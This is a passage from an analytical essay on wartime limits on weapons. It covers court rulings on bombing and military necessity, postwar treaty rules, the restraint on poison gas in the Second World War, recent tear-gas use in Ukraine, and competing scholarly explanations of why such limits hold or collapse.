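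The court then accepted that area bombing might sometimes be lawful where many military targets stood close together, but found that neither Hiroshima nor Nagasaki was such a place. Dropping a bomb that destroyed a whole city had the same effect as bombing blind, even if the crew aimed at a military target. The judges also rejected the argument that total war had turned everyone into a combatant. They held that the bombs broke the ban on causing unnecessary suffering, because the injuries were at least as cruel as those from poison gas.

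The survivors still lost, because the court decided that individuals could not claim damages under international law and so had no claims for Japan to give up. The judgment confirmed the limit but did not enforce it. Its legal argument is persuasive on most points, but the judgment came from a court in the country that had suffered the attack, and the United States took no part in the case.

### Necessity in the Hostages and Krupp cases

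Dönitz benefited because both sides had waged submarine warfare in similar ways. Other defendants claimed that Germany had been fighting for its survival, but American judges at Nuremberg rejected that defence in two judgments of 1948.

In the Hostages case, Field Marshal Wilhelm List and other generals were tried for mass executions in occupied Yugoslavia and Greece, where German orders called for shooting 50 or 100 people for every German soldier killed. The judges held that military necessity does not justify breaking a firm rule, and that an army must obey the law "even if it results in the loss of a battle or even a war".

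The same judges acquitted General Lothar Rendulic on one charge. His troops had burned down most of the buildings in the Norwegian province of Finnmark as they retreated in 1944, because he expected Soviet forces to follow them. The Soviet forces did not follow far, and the judges doubted that the destruction had been necessary. But the Hague rule on enemy property had an exception for necessity, and the judges assessed his decision by the situation as it had appeared to him, since he had honestly believed that the danger was urgent. A sincere but mistaken belief could excuse a commander only where the rule had such an exception.

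The Krupp case concerned the managers of an arms company that had taken over factories in occupied countries and used forced labour. The judges rejected the claim that a state could ignore the laws of war when it considered its position critical, because this would abolish those laws. They wrote that the rules "comprise the law for such emergency".

The courts clearly rejected Kriegsraison, but these were not especially hard cases. The defendants came from a defeated enemy that had started the war, and neither shooting villagers nor working prisoners to death was likely to save Germany. No court had to rule that a government on the winning side should have accepted defeat rather than break the law.

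### How states rewrote the rules

States strengthened the law on civilians in two stages. The Geneva Conventions of 1949 mainly protected people who were in enemy hands or out of the fight. They contained little about bombing, and draft rules on it that the ICRC issued in 1956 failed for lack of government support. The first additional protocol to the conventions, agreed in 1977, finally dealt with the methods of warfare used in the Second World War.

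| Practice in the Second World War | Later treaty rule |
|---|---|
| Shooting hostages | The fourth Geneva Convention (1949) bans taking hostages |
| Leaving the shipwrecked without help | The second Geneva Convention (1949) requires all possible measures to find and collect them after each engagement |
| Area bombing | The 1977 protocol bans treating separate military objectives in a town as a single target |
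| Bombing to break morale | The 1977 protocol bans attacks on civilians, including those meant mainly to spread terror |
| Bombing civilians in reprisal | The 1977 protocol bans reprisals against civilians |
| Starving civilians | The 1977 protocol bans starvation as a method of warfare |

The 1977 protocol also defined a military objective more carefully than the 1923 draft had. The object must make an effective contribution to military action, and destroying it must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. More than 170 states have joined the protocol, but the United States, India and Israel have not.

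Some states that joined the protocol, which bans area bombing, kept exceptions for extreme cases. When Britain ratified it in 1998, it declared that if an enemy made serious and deliberate attacks on British civilians, it might respond with measures the protocol otherwise forbids. It would do so only to make the enemy stop, and only after a warning and a decision at the highest level of government. Britain and France also declared that the protocol did not apply to nuclear weapons, which might matter most in a war for survival.

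### The submarine protocol in modern manuals

The 1977 protocol left the law on attacking ships at sea largely unchanged. The 1936 submarine protocol still binds the United States but not China, which never signed it, according to Harbin. Navies have adjusted the 1936 protocol through their own manuals.

Under the 2017 edition of the US Navy's handbook for commanders, submarines should still search for survivors after an engagement unless doing so would cause "undue additional hazard" or prevent them from accomplishing their mission. In that case, they should report the survivors' position when they can. This is almost exactly the standard that Nimitz described in 1946. The handbook now permits conduct that the Nuremberg judges considered a breach when Dönitz ordered it.

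The handbook also lists merchant ships that lose their protection, including those in an enemy convoy and those helping enemy intelligence. The broadest exception applies when the enemy has integrated its merchant fleet into its war effort and obeying the protocol would put the submarine in imminent danger or defeat its mission. This exception would probably have covered most of the American submarine campaign against Japan.

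Under a draft manual by Canadian military lawyers, which Fenrick describes, the government, not the submarine captain, would decide whether the enemy's merchant fleet as a whole had joined the war effort. It would consider whether the enemy state controlled cargoes, organized convoys, armed merchant ships, and ordered them to report sightings and ram submarines. Much the same facts had led the Nuremberg judges to clear Dönitz over attacks on British ships. This approach is more honest than keeping a rule nobody expects to follow, and it leaves the decision to people who can be held responsible for it. But a major trading nation at war would meet most of these tests within weeks, so few enemy ships would stay protected for long.

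Harbin, a US Navy lawyer, argues that keeping impractical rules undermines respect for the law. But under the old text, a captain or a government still has to explain why an exception applies, and a limited war may leave time for that. The legal scholar Howard Levie, whom Harbin quotes, expected states to find reasons to ignore the protocol in a third world war, but thought pressure from neutral countries might make them obey it in a smaller one. There is little evidence to test this. As of February 2025, the Lieber Institute article counted only three submarine torpedo attacks since 1945, all on warships.

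### Broken limits in later wars

The postwar trials and the new Geneva Conventions did not quickly restore the limits on bombing. In November 1950, five years after the Nuremberg trial opened, General Douglas MacArthur ordered his air force to destroy every factory, city and village between the front line in Korea and the Chinese border, with a few exceptions.

The rules did influence later courts. In May 1995 Milan Martić, a leader of the Serbs in Croatia, ordered rockets carrying cluster munitions to be fired at Zagreb after a Croatian offensive. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted him of this and other crimes in 2007 and sentenced him to 35 years. His defence called the attack a reprisal, but the judges found that he had neither exhausted other means nor given a formal warning. In a different case in 2000, the tribunal had rejected outright the tu quoque defence, that the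 enemy had committed similar crimes, reasoning that the duty to spare civilians does not depend on what the enemy does.

In March 2024 the International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for two Russian commanders, one the head of long-range aviation, over missile strikes on Ukraine's electricity network. In 1945 no international court had charged an air commander with bombing a city, so the law had changed. Enforcement still depended on who held the accused. Martić was a leader on a losing side who surrendered to the tribunal, while a nuclear-armed state that rejected the court's authority protected the Russian commanders.

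## Retaliation and moral stigma: why poison gas was mostly withheld

The unratified 1922 treaty on submarines also banned poison gas, and diplomats at Geneva revived the ban in 1925. Germany, Britain and the United States kept to it against one another throughout the Second World War, although all three broke the submarine rules and bombed cities.

The three main explanations for this restraint are that governments feared retaliation, that they regarded gas as shameful, and that they thought it was not worth using. Each leads to a different expectation about what a government will do when it thinks its state is about to fall.

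### A promise not to use gas first

According to *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (Zanders, 2025), the protocol began as an American proposal at a conference on arms exports to restrict sales of poison gas. States without a chemical industry objected that this would leave them unable to retaliate in kind against a neighbour that could make its own. The delegates concluded that a trade ban was worth little unless everyone also gave up using gas, so they wrote a separate agreement banning its use. At Poland's request, the agreement also covered bacteriological warfare.

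The 1925 Geneva Protocol banned the use in war of "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases" (NTI, *1925 Geneva Protocol Text*). It let states go on making and storing gas, and had no way to check what they did with it.

The parties to the Geneva Protocol agreed to be bound only "as between themselves". Zanders infers from this phrase that a state owed nothing to an enemy outside the Protocol, such as a colony or a rebel group, and that if one party used gas, its victim could reply with gas. Many governments spelled this out in reservations, which are conditions a state attaches when it joins a treaty. ProCon's *Geneva Protocol* lists the Soviet Union (1928) and Britain (1930) among those that reserved both points. For such states the ban amounted to "a no-first-use agreement", as NTI's *Geneva Protocol*, a summary by an American non-proliferation group, puts it.

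Reciprocity was therefore part of the rule from the start. Governments had kept the right to answer gas with gas, so they did not have to justify doing so as a reprisal.

### Who used gas, and against whom

States used gas against weaker opponents before 1925. The Trench's *Geneva Protocol at 90* records that British forces used a new gas device against the Bolsheviks in 1919 and that Spain used several chemical agents against Berber rebels in Morocco between 1921 and 1927.

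Italy used mustard gas, which blisters the skin and lungs, in Ethiopia from December 1935. Its aircraft dropped the gas in bombs and later sprayed it. Both countries had joined the Protocol by then, so this was a plain breach, though Italy defended it as a reprisal for Ethiopian atrocities. Ethiopia had no gas and almost no aircraft.

Japan used gas in China between 1937 and 1945, more than 2,000 times by the Chinese count, with agents ranging from irritants to mustard gas. Japan had signed the Protocol but did not ratify it until 1970, so the treaty gave China no protection. In June 1942 President Roosevelt warned that the United States would retaliate in kind if Japan kept using gas against China or any other ally. Japanese troops threw a few grenades filled with prussic acid at British tanks in Burma, but Japan never used gas on a large scale against British or American forces.

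Britain, Germany and the United States did not use gas in battle against one another. On the eastern front, however, German troops forced gas or smoke into quarries near Kerch in 1942 to drive out the Soviet soldiers and civilians sheltering there. Historians disagree about whether it was poison gas.

All the main powers kept stocks of gas ready. In December 1943 German bombers hit the American ship *John Harvey* in the Italian port of Bari. The ship was secretly carrying 2,000 mustard gas bombs, which the Allies meant to use only if Germany used gas first. The leaking gas injured more than 600 servicemen, of whom more than 80 died. Neither side treated the disaster as the start of gas warfare.

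Germany used carbon monoxide and hydrogen cyanide to murder millions of people, most of them Jews, in camps and vans. This crime was separate from gas warfare and does not change the battlefield record, but it shows that Hitler's government had no general aversion to killing people with gas.

### Three proposals to use it

On 15 June 1940, as France was collapsing, the head of the British army, General Sir John Dill, proposed spraying mustard gas from aircraft on any German troops landing on British beaches. He thought they would make an excellent target because they would be crowded together and disorganised. Dill knew that Britain had promised not to use gas first, but he argued that its survival was at stake. One of his generals, Henderson, replied that if Britain did this, "some of us would begin to wonder whether it really mattered which side won".

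Dill withdrew the paper, but Churchill took up the idea two weeks later and saw no need to wait for the Germans to use gas first. Britain had little gas in stock, so factories increased production while the RAF fitted aircraft with spray tanks. General Alan Brooke, who took command of the forces defending Britain that July, wrote after the war that he had "every intention of using sprayed mustard gas on the beaches".

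Britain kept the limit on gas in 1940, but it had prepared to break it, and the one event that would have tested the limit, a German invasion, never happened.

Churchill raised the subject again on 6 July 1944, three weeks after German flying bombs began to hit London. He asked the chiefs of staff for a "cold-blooded calculation" of what gas could do to German cities. He wrote that he would use it only if it was "life or death for us" or would shorten the war by a year. He dismissed moral objections as a matter of fashion, like the length of women's skirts. Everyone had used gas in the previous war, he argued, and nobody now objected to bombing cities.

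The chiefs' planners advised against it. They expected gas to help the Allied armies in Normandy only briefly and then to slow them down. Germany would retaliate against London, and the planners thought the German police could control a frightened population more easily than the British government could. Churchill was unconvinced but dropped the matter, complaining that he could not "make head against the parsons and the warriors at the same time".

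On 29 May 1945, during the battle for Okinawa, the American army chief, General George Marshall, suggested to the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, that American troops might use gas against the last Japanese positions on the islands. They would saturate an area and stand back until the defenders were too sick to fight. Marshall thought gas was no less humane than phosphorus or flamethrowers, and he did not intend to use it against civilians.

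No treaty barred Marshall's proposal, since the United States did not join the Protocol until 1975 and Japan was not a party either. The main obstacle was Roosevelt's public promise in 1943 that the country would not use gas unless its enemies did so first. Admiral William Leahy, the president's chief of staff, pointed out that this was still the policy. The army studied the idea and moved some gas stocks, but the war ended before a president had to decide.

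### Fear of retaliation

On this explanation, states use gas against enemies that cannot reply in kind and withhold it from those that can. The pattern of use fits this very well. Ethiopia, China and the Moroccan rebels could not retaliate, while Britain and Germany could each have gassed the other's cities. Japan used gas against China but not against the United States in the same years. The explanation also fits Iraq's use of mustard gas and nerve agents against Iran in the 1980s, and the Syrian government's use of sarin, a nerve agent, against rebel-held suburbs of Damascus in 2013.

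German decisions provide the best direct evidence of why gas was withheld. Germany had thousands of tons of tabun, a nerve agent far deadlier than anything the Allies possessed. Its experts wrongly told Hitler that the Allies probably had nerve agents too. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, testified at Nuremberg that some Nazi leaders wanted to use gas late in the war. He said sensible army officers thought this "utterly insane" because the Allies controlled the air and German cities had no protection.

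Scharre and Lamberth generalise from such cases, arguing that fear of enemy reprisal restrains armies in wartime and international disapproval does not.

But Britain and Germany could also retaliate in kind for the bombing of cities, and that threat restrained them only briefly. In *Norms and Deterrence* (1996), the political scientists Richard Price and Nina Tannenwald ask why the threat of retaliation worked for gas when it had failed for bombing, which went on to kill hundreds of thousands of people. Part of the answer may be that "no gas" was the kind of conspicuous limit Schelling described.

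The other difficulty is that the United States still withheld gas in the Pacific in 1945, when Japan could no longer do much to American cities. American planners still had to consider that Japan might use gas against Chinese civilians, and while Germany was fighting, Britain feared that gas warfare in Asia would spread to Europe. Germany's surrender in May 1945 removed the second concern, and Marshall made his proposal that same month.

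### Usefulness and preparation

Perhaps the armies did not much want gas. In the First World War it caused only about one per cent of battle deaths, partly because soldiers soon had masks. It depended on the wind, and mustard gas contaminated ground that an attacker then had to cross. Gas would have hindered the German army of 1940, which won by moving fast. That army also relied on horses for much of its transport, and Hermann Göring reportedly said after the war that Germany had no good gas mask for them.

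This helps to explain why generals seldom asked for gas. Legro goes further, tracing the difference between gas and the other two weapons to what armed forces believed about how to fight. But it does not explain the three proposals to use gas, because troops packed onto a beach and soldiers sealed in a cave were nearly ideal targets for it, and the officers who made the proposals thought it would work.

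The ban may also partly explain why gas was not very useful. An army that expects never to use a weapon first will not train with it much or move it forward, so the weapon will be inconvenient when a crisis comes. Britain's small stock of gas in June 1940 is an example. The ban may therefore have made gas less likely to be used years before anyone had to decide whether to use it.

### Stigma

Price and Tannenwald argue that gas carried a stigma that its physical effects alone cannot explain. Governments came to believe that a civilised state did not use it. On their account, deterrence depended on this stigma, because leaders could treat gas as a limit and expect the enemy to recognise the same limit only if everyone already regarded gas as different from other weapons.

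The stigma against gas was selective. Zanders records that in 1920 the League of Nations' military advisers called gas cruel, "though not more so than certain other methods", provided that armies used it only against combatants. Legro notes that the Allies in the Pacific came to accept burning Japanese soldiers alive in caves with flamethrowers, while some of them considered gas illegitimate for the same task. Marshall had seen this inconsistency and hoped it would help his case for using gas. The United States dropped atomic bombs on two cities in August 1945 but never used gas during the war.

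That sequence is the strongest evidence for stigma as a cause. No treaty restrained the United States, it had little fear of retaliation, and its army chief thought gas would save American lives. The remaining restraints were a presidential promise and the expectation that the public would object. But restraint was already weakening. The *Chicago Tribune* had called for gas in March 1945 under the headline "You Can Cook Them Better with Gas", and by June about four in ten Americans told pollsters they would support using it if it saved American soldiers.

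Stigma explains much less of Germany's restraint. A government that was murdering people with gas every day is unlikely to have withheld it from the battlefield out of moral discomfort, although some of its officers may have felt such discomfort. The two sides could therefore observe the same limit for different reasons. Roosevelt seems to have sincerely disliked gas, while Hitler seems mainly to have feared the consequences of using it, and each could rely on the other's restraint without sharing his motive.

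### When survival is sacred too

In *Unthinkable and Tragic* (2013), the political scientist Thomas Dolan uses psychological research on values that people treat as sacred to examine how a taboo on a weapon breaks down in wartime. Most people refuse to trade such a value for money or convenience, and are offended if someone suggests it. But if keeping one sacred value means giving up another, they face a tragic choice. They will deliberate over it, and sometimes they break the taboo. A parent who would never otherwise consider stealing might steal medicine for a dying child, feeling that both choices were terrible.

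For gas, this means the taboo should be strong when breaking it would only make a battle easier, and weaker when a leader believes gas would save the nation or the lives of its soldiers. Dill invoked the nation's existence, Churchill a matter of life or death, and Marshall the chance to spare American troops. All three thought they could now discuss gas, though none treated it as just another weapon.

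Henderson's reply to Dill complicates the argument. He believed that keeping the promise was part of what Britain was fighting for, so a Britain that used gas would have lost something essential even if it had won. People who hold such a taboo will not necessarily abandon it to survive, because they see it as part of what they are trying to preserve. But Churchill and Brooke sided with Dill, and they would have made the decision in a crisis.

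Dolan's argument is hard to test because nearly any wartime measure can be described as saving lives. Churchill's second condition for using gas, that it would shorten the war by a year, shows how broadly that description can apply. By July 1944 Britain was in no danger of conquest, and his reasoning came close to the broad form of Kriegsraison.

Even so, the argument implies that stigma is least reliable when a country's survival is at stake. In 1940 the obstacles to using gas were weakening. In 1944 and 1945 leaders began to consider proposals to use it, but obstacles other than stigma stopped them. Military planners expected retaliation and little gain, and someone would have had to openly reverse an earlier president's promise.

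Fear of retaliation should last longer, but it too might fail once a government has nothing left to lose. The closest test is Germany in the spring of 1945. Enemy armies were conquering the country, it had a large stock of nerve agent, and Hitler said he did not care whether the German people survived him. Germany still did not use the gas, but it had few aircraft left to deliver it, its railways had broken down, and Speer and other officials did not want to make the defeat worse. In this one case the limit held until the state collapsed, but it is uncertain how much the limit itself explains Germany's restraint.

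### Tear gas and chloropicrin in Ukraine

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 closed the gaps in the Protocol. Zanders points out that the convention's parties promise "never under any circumstances" to use chemical weapons, so an enemy's breach no longer frees them to reply in kind. They must also destroy their stocks, which the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), an inspectorate in The Hague, verifies. The convention bans tear gas as a method of warfare but still allows police to use it.

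OPCW laboratories have confirmed the presence of CS, a tear gas, at the front in Ukraine on three separate visits. In November 2024 the OPCW (2024) reported finding it in a grenade and in soil from a trench. In February 2025 the OPCW (2025) found it in grenades from further incidents. In the third case, on 28 February 2025, a Ukrainian border guard near the village of Mariivka intercepted a drone's video feed and realised that the drone was heading for his dugout. His commander shot at it. The OPCW's *Report of the Technical Assistance Visit* (2025) describes how two laboratories, working separately, later found CS in two grenades that lay by the wreck.

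The inspectors did not say who had used the gas. In November 2026 Ukraine sent the OPCW's members its own report on the first incident, which the Associated Press called the first investigation to link CS to the Russian military, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian investigation finds Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops, AP reports* (2026). *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that the OPCW found Ukraine had handled the evidence properly, and that Russia's envoy called a key piece of it a fabrication.

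Chloropicrin would be a more serious breach. Armies used it as a choking agent in the First World War, and it can kill in an enclosed space such as a dugout. The Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Russia further intensifies its use of chemical weapons in Ukraine* (2025) states that Dutch and German intelligence had confirmed that Russia was using it and that such attacks had become standard practice. Aleshin (2026) reported for Russian state television that Russia denies this and accuses Ukraine of using chloropicrin twice in early 2026. The OPCW has confirmed neither accusation. When Ukraine (2026) summarised the laboratories' findings for the OPCW's governing council in March, it named only CS.

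The gas has killed few people directly. Ukraine had counted more than 9,000 chemical attacks by July 2025 and attributed at least three deaths to exposure. The gas drives soldiers out of their trenches into the open, where ordinary weapons kill them. American forces used CS, a tear gas, in much the same way in Vietnam, claiming that the Geneva Protocol did not cover it. They did not go on to use lethal gas. In the First World War, however, lethal gas followed tear gas. France used tear gas in 1914, and Germany released chlorine at Ypres the following spring.

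On the confirmed evidence, the ban has weakened for the least lethal agents. Repeated use of tear gas in battle breaks the Convention, and the rule against any gas is less clear once soldiers expect some every week. The ban on the deadliest agents still holds in this war, since inspectors have found no nerve agent or mustard gas at the front. But if the intelligence on chloropicrin is right, Russia has already used a lethal agent.

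The Russian attacks better fit the older pattern of an army using gas on an enemy that has no chemical weapons to retaliate with. Existential pressure does not explain them, because Ukraine is the state that faces conquest. Ukraine and its supporters can respond with diplomatic pressure. Dunya News' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use* (2026), a Reuters report, describes a joint demand by 34 states and the European Union that Russia stop. The same week, Russia failed for the fourth consecutive time to win a seat on the OPCW's Executive Council, according to the Ukrainian news agency UNN (2026). By then Ukraine had counted more than 14,000 attacks.

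## Military beliefs and military value: which explanation fits the record

By the end of 1940 Britain and Germany had abandoned their limits on submarines and on bombing cities, but they did not use gas in battle against each other at any point during the war. The same two governments were fighting the same war, so the stakes alone cannot explain the difference. Scholars have offered three main explanations: armed forces keep limits on weapons they do not want to use, enemies keep limits when each expects the other to answer a breach, and states give up only weapons of little military value.

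### Legro's argument about military culture

Legro borrows an idea from business research. Many analysts concluded that shared beliefs explained why Japanese firms did better than Western ones with similar formal structures. Armed forces also have a culture, a set of shared beliefs about the right way to fight a war. These beliefs shape how the services spend money, train and promote, and so determine which options look practical when war comes. Officers will treat an enemy's accident as deliberate and press for escalation if a forbidden weapon suits their service's culture, but will play down even real provocations if it does not.

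Legro tests this on accidents that broke or could have broken a limit, and on governments' responses to them. He compares it with three older theories. The first is based on "friction", Carl von Clausewitz's word for the confusion and chance of war. Friction should produce accidents wherever operations are complex and information is poor. The second is the "security dilemma", in which one state's precautions make another feel less safe. It predicts escalation where striking first brings a large advantage. The third, standard organisation theory, holds that all armed forces want autonomy and victory, so they will tend to use any weapon they have routines for.

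In the table, "yes" means that a theory predicted an accident or escalation, or that one happened.

| Case | Friction | Security dilemma | Organisation theory | Culture | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British submarine sinks another, September 1939 | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| British submarine meets the *Bremen*, December 1939 | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| German submarine meets the *Athenia*, September 1939 | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
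| Britain's response to bombs on London, August 1940 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Germany's response to British raids, May 1940 | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Britain's response to gas incidents | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Germany's response to gas incidents | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Culture fits all seven cases, organisation theory three, and the other two theories two each.

The British submarine *Triton* mistakenly sank another, the *Oxley*, a week after the *Athenia* went down. British submariners had a tradition of hunting other submarines, while German crews trained to attack merchant ships, and Legro thinks each crew made the kind of mistake its service had prepared it to make. The Royal Navy believed that battleships decided wars at sea and that submarines were for weaker powers. Geography does not fully explain this belief. Until the late 1930s the navy expected its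 main enemy to be Japan, which depended on sea trade, yet it never seriously considered blockading Japan with cheap submarines.

The two air forces differed just as much. German plans ranked destroying enemy air power first, supporting the army and navy second, and anything resembling strategic bombing last, though the historian Williamson Murray argues that Germany did emphasise strategic bombing. The RAF had built itself around attacking the enemy's homeland, and Trenchard was known for keeping only officers who agreed with him. In 1939 Churchill doubted that air power would change the essentials of war. By July 1940, two months after he became prime minister, he saw no way to win without an "absolutely devastating, exterminating attack" by heavy bombers. Legro attributes the change largely to RAF advice and the lack of other ready plans.

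The gas incidents are his most striking evidence. In September 1939 Polish troops defending a bridge at Jasło killed and injured German soldiers with mustard gas. The German command assumed that Poland's leaders had not ordered it, and General Franz Halder stopped the foreign ministry from using the incident as propaganda. In the summer of 1941 German commanders received five reports of Soviet gas attacks. Twelve soldiers had mustard gas wounds, but the commanders accepted only that the enemy might have dropped a single gas bomb. At Anzio in Italy, a German shell hit an Allied store of chemical munitions and gas drifted towards the German lines. The Allied commander told his German counterpart that it was an accident, and the German believed him. Britain had not shown the same restraint when twelve bombers strayed over London.

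### Where the argument runs into trouble

One of the seven cases does not involve a limit, since no rule protected the *Oxley* from a torpedo. The outcome of some of the others depends on how long a period Legro considers. Germany ignored the British raids of May 1940 but began the Blitz in September. The *Salmon* spared the *Bremen* in December 1939, but four months later British submarines had orders to sink ships on sight. Legro can reply that his article sets aside deliberate decisions like these, but they still ended limits that had survived several accidents.

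The US Navy fits Legro's argument less well. He groups it with the Royal Navy as a service that neglected the submarine between the wars, despite the submarine's potential value against Japan. His argument would lead us to expect American restraint, but the navy ordered unrestricted submarine warfare on its first day of war.

The British army does not fit neatly either. In Legro's account, its officers had disliked gas since the First World War, when civilian chemists interfered in their work, and its regiments looked down on technical specialists. Yet in June 1940 Dill, the head of the army, proposed spraying mustard gas on the beaches, and Brooke was ready to do it. By 1944, when Britain was no longer in danger of invasion, the military planners were again resisting Churchill over gas. This suggests that a service's dislike of a weapon protects a limit on its use during most of a war, but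 may not when invasion seems imminent.

Some of the restraint also had strategic reasons. In 1942 Britain ignored good evidence that Japan was using gas in China, because it feared Japanese gas attacks on India. Legro answers that the chiefs of staff still would not accept the evidence in 1944, when India was safe. That is a fair reply, but by then the chiefs had other reasons to avoid a gas war, including the risk of German retaliation against London.

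Culture helps explain who broke a limit first. Germany was the first to abandon the submarine rules, and Britain was the first to move towards bombing the enemy's homeland. Culture is much less useful for explaining whether a limit lasted to the end of the war.

### Morrow on shared expectations

The political scientist James Morrow puts the relationship between enemies at the centre of his explanation, in draft book chapters for IILJ's *Hauser Globalization Colloquium Fall 2009*, a seminar series at New York University. No police force stands behind the laws of war, so the warring sides have to enforce them themselves. Morrow uses the idea of an equilibrium from game theory, in which each side's conduct is its best reply to the other's and both sides expect that conduct, so neither gains by changing course alone.

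A public treaty helps states know what to expect of each other, because it sets out what each has undertaken to do, but it cannot make obeying worthwhile. A law can therefore fail because a state openly rejects it, or because states accept it and still do better by breaking it. States also have to control their own soldiers, because an enemy may mistake the soldiers' crimes for policy.

Morrow opens with a case in which the two sides' expectations diverged badly. On 15 August 1945, after hearing the emperor announce Japan's surrender, Japanese officers beheaded seventeen captured American airmen outside Fukuoka. A Japanese law of 1942 made air raids on Japan a crime punishable by death, and one of the officers later testified that it was meant to deter further raids. The United States regarded the raids as lawful and the executions as murder. Because the two sides disagreed about who had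 broken the law, punishing the airmen could not restore a limit that both recognised.

Reciprocity restrains a government only if it expects to survive long enough for retaliation to outweigh what it gains by attacking. Suppose a surprise gas attack would be worth 10 units to a government, and the enemy's retaliation would then take away 4 units a month. If the government expects to fight for at least three more months, it would lose more than it gains. If it expects to fall within a month, it would lose at most 4 units, and the threat of retaliation no longer restrains it. Other restraints, such as fear of trial or concern for the population, could still hold it back.

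This explanation fits the submarine case well. The Royal Navy had cleared much of Germany's merchant shipping from the sea early in the war, so Britain could do Germany little harm by breaking the same rule in return. The explanation also fits the restraint over gas, but not the bombing of cities, where the threat of retaliation soon stopped deterring attacks.

In Morrow's summary of the twentieth-century record, states generally followed the treaties on chemical weapons, generally failed to keep limits on targeting civilians, and kept the rules on prisoners in some wars but not others. In later statistical work on wars between states, he found that each side's compliance tended to follow the other's, especially when both had ratified the relevant treaty. This supports reciprocity but does not rule out Legro's explanation. If two enemies both leave their gas in storage, they may be deterring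 each other, or neither may want to use it, and the data would look the same in both cases.

### Three lists of factors

Other scholars ask which traits make a weapon easy or hard to limit. Watts (2015), in *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*, names six. States resist limits on weapons that are effective, already widely deployed, or disruptive to the existing balance of power, and on weapons whose wounds ordinary field hospitals can treat. Public notoriety makes a weapon easier to limit, while novelty can make it easier or harder.

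Crootof (2015), also a legal scholar, identifies eight traits of successful bans from cases including crossbows, submarines, landmines and blinding lasers. A ban is more likely to succeed if the weapon causes needless suffering, is inherently indiscriminate, is ineffective, or has a substitute. It also helps if the ban is clear and narrow, builds on earlier rules, and has an active public campaign and enough committed states behind it. She does not think the argument about suffering adds much by itself, because nearly every campaign makes it.

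Scharre and Lamberth build on both lists and sort the factors into two groups, desirability and feasibility. A limit's desirability depends on how the weapon's military value compares with its perceived horror. Its feasibility depends on whether the limit is clear, whether armed forces can comply with it, whether states can verify each other's compliance, and how many states have to cooperate.

| Factor | Watts | Crootof | Scharre and Lamberth |
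|---|---|---|---|
| Military value | Perhaps the most important factor | Most failed bans covered very effective weapons with no substitute | The most important part of desirability |
| Clarity | Not listed | Clear and narrow bans do better | Essential, and simple rules work best |
| Detecting breaches | Not listed | A benefit of clear rules | Essential where restraint depends on reciprocity |
| Public opinion | Can overcome other resistance | Helps but is not decisive | Not a main factor |
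| Which states join | Not listed | State commitment is the best indicator | Fewer necessary parties make success likelier |

All three lists include military value as a major obstacle. Scharre and Lamberth report that Watts and Crootof both rank it highest, but Crootof declines to weigh her factors and calls state commitment the best indicator of a ban's success. Her indicator has limited use for prediction because it doesn't explain what keeps states committed during a war.

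Watts thinks the bans on chemical weapons may owe as much to the weapons' ineffectiveness as to the suffering they cause. But Crootof says gas has proved useful in many situations and treats the ban as an exception to the general pattern. Scharre and Lamberth point out that even the threat of gas makes soldiers fight in masks, which slows them down and makes their aim worse.

They also differ on what kind of rule to write. Watts finds that states with a widely deployed weapon will sometimes accept limits on its use but not a ban. Scharre and Lamberth find that partial limits on use, such as those on submarines and bombing, collapsed in wartime, and that complete bans did better. Both findings can be true, because Watts mainly asks what states will agree to, while Scharre and Lamberth ask what restrains them afterwards. If both are true, limits on the use of such weapons may be easier to negotiate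 than bans but harder to keep in wartime.

The 1995 ban on blinding lasers avoids this difficulty because it is a complete ban on a narrow class of weapon. It forbids lasers designed to blind people permanently but allows lasers for aiming and for temporary dazzling. Crootof (2015) notes in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* that no state has used the banned weapon in armed conflict. But states gave up little by accepting the ban, so their compliance is no evidence of how a limit that required them to give up more would fare in a war for survival.

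In that article Crootof combines her list of factors with Watts's, making twelve, and finds that only one, public campaigning, favours a ban on autonomous weapons. Watts (2016), in *Autonomous weapons*, also thought a specific treaty unlikely in the near future. These forecasts are about whether states will agree to a limit, not whether they would keep one.

### Testing the explanations against each other

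There are too few cases to separate these explanations with confidence. Eight factors, each present or absent, can combine in 256 ways, but Crootof's historical review covers only nine kinds of weapon. The factors that favour a limit also tend to occur together. The ban on gas was clear, both sides could retaliate, their armies had little enthusiasm for the weapon, and the public hated it. Any one of these might have been enough to sustain the limit, or all of them might have been necessary.

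Governments also have to judge a weapon's value before they know how the war will go, and they often judge badly. The RAF overrated night bombing until the Butt Report. The Royal Navy believed that its sonar had made submarines little threat to battleships, and according to Legro it never tested the device critically enough to find the flaws. Decisions therefore depend on how valuable officers and ministers believe a weapon is. The services supply most of the evidence for that belief, so the explanations based on military value and military culture are closer than they first appear.

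A weapon's value should be judged by what people wrote about it beforehand, not by whether anyone used it. If the fact that armies left gas in storage is taken as proof that it was useless, and its uselessness is then used to explain why they left it there, no evidence could count against the theory. According to a British review in 1939, chemical troops were expected to play a larger part in the next war than in the last. After trials that December, British officers called gas sprayed from aircraft "a potential weapon of great value". These judgements count against Watts's suggestion that states limited gas because it did not work. They support Legro, because the British army rated gas highly on paper but neglected it in practice.

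The cultural explanation can become circular in the same way, if the only evidence that a navy favored submarines is that it used them. Legro mostly avoids this by relying on pre-war doctrine, training and equipment, but he chose and interpreted the cases knowing how they had ended.

On balance, believed military value best explains why the submarine rules fell so quickly, including in the US Navy, where culture would lead us to expect the opposite. Enemies' capacity to retaliate best explains why states used gas on some and not on others. Culture helps most in explaining timing and how governments responded to accidents. The effect of the law itself is less clear. Scharre and Lamberth see little or no connection between a limit's legal status and its success, whereas Morrow thinks treaties help by settling what each side should expect. The Second World War record cannot settle this disagreement,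 because navies broke a binding treaty on submarines while the United States kept to a limit on gas that was only a policy.

### Six questions to ask about a limit

These explanations suggest six properties to check before a war puts a limit to the test.

- Military cost: what does a state give up by obeying, and can it do the same job by lawful means? Officers' pre-war estimates matter here even when they are wrong, because governments act on them.
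- Clarity: would both sides agree on whether a particular act breaks the limit? "No gas" passes easily, while "reasonable care" in bombing does not.
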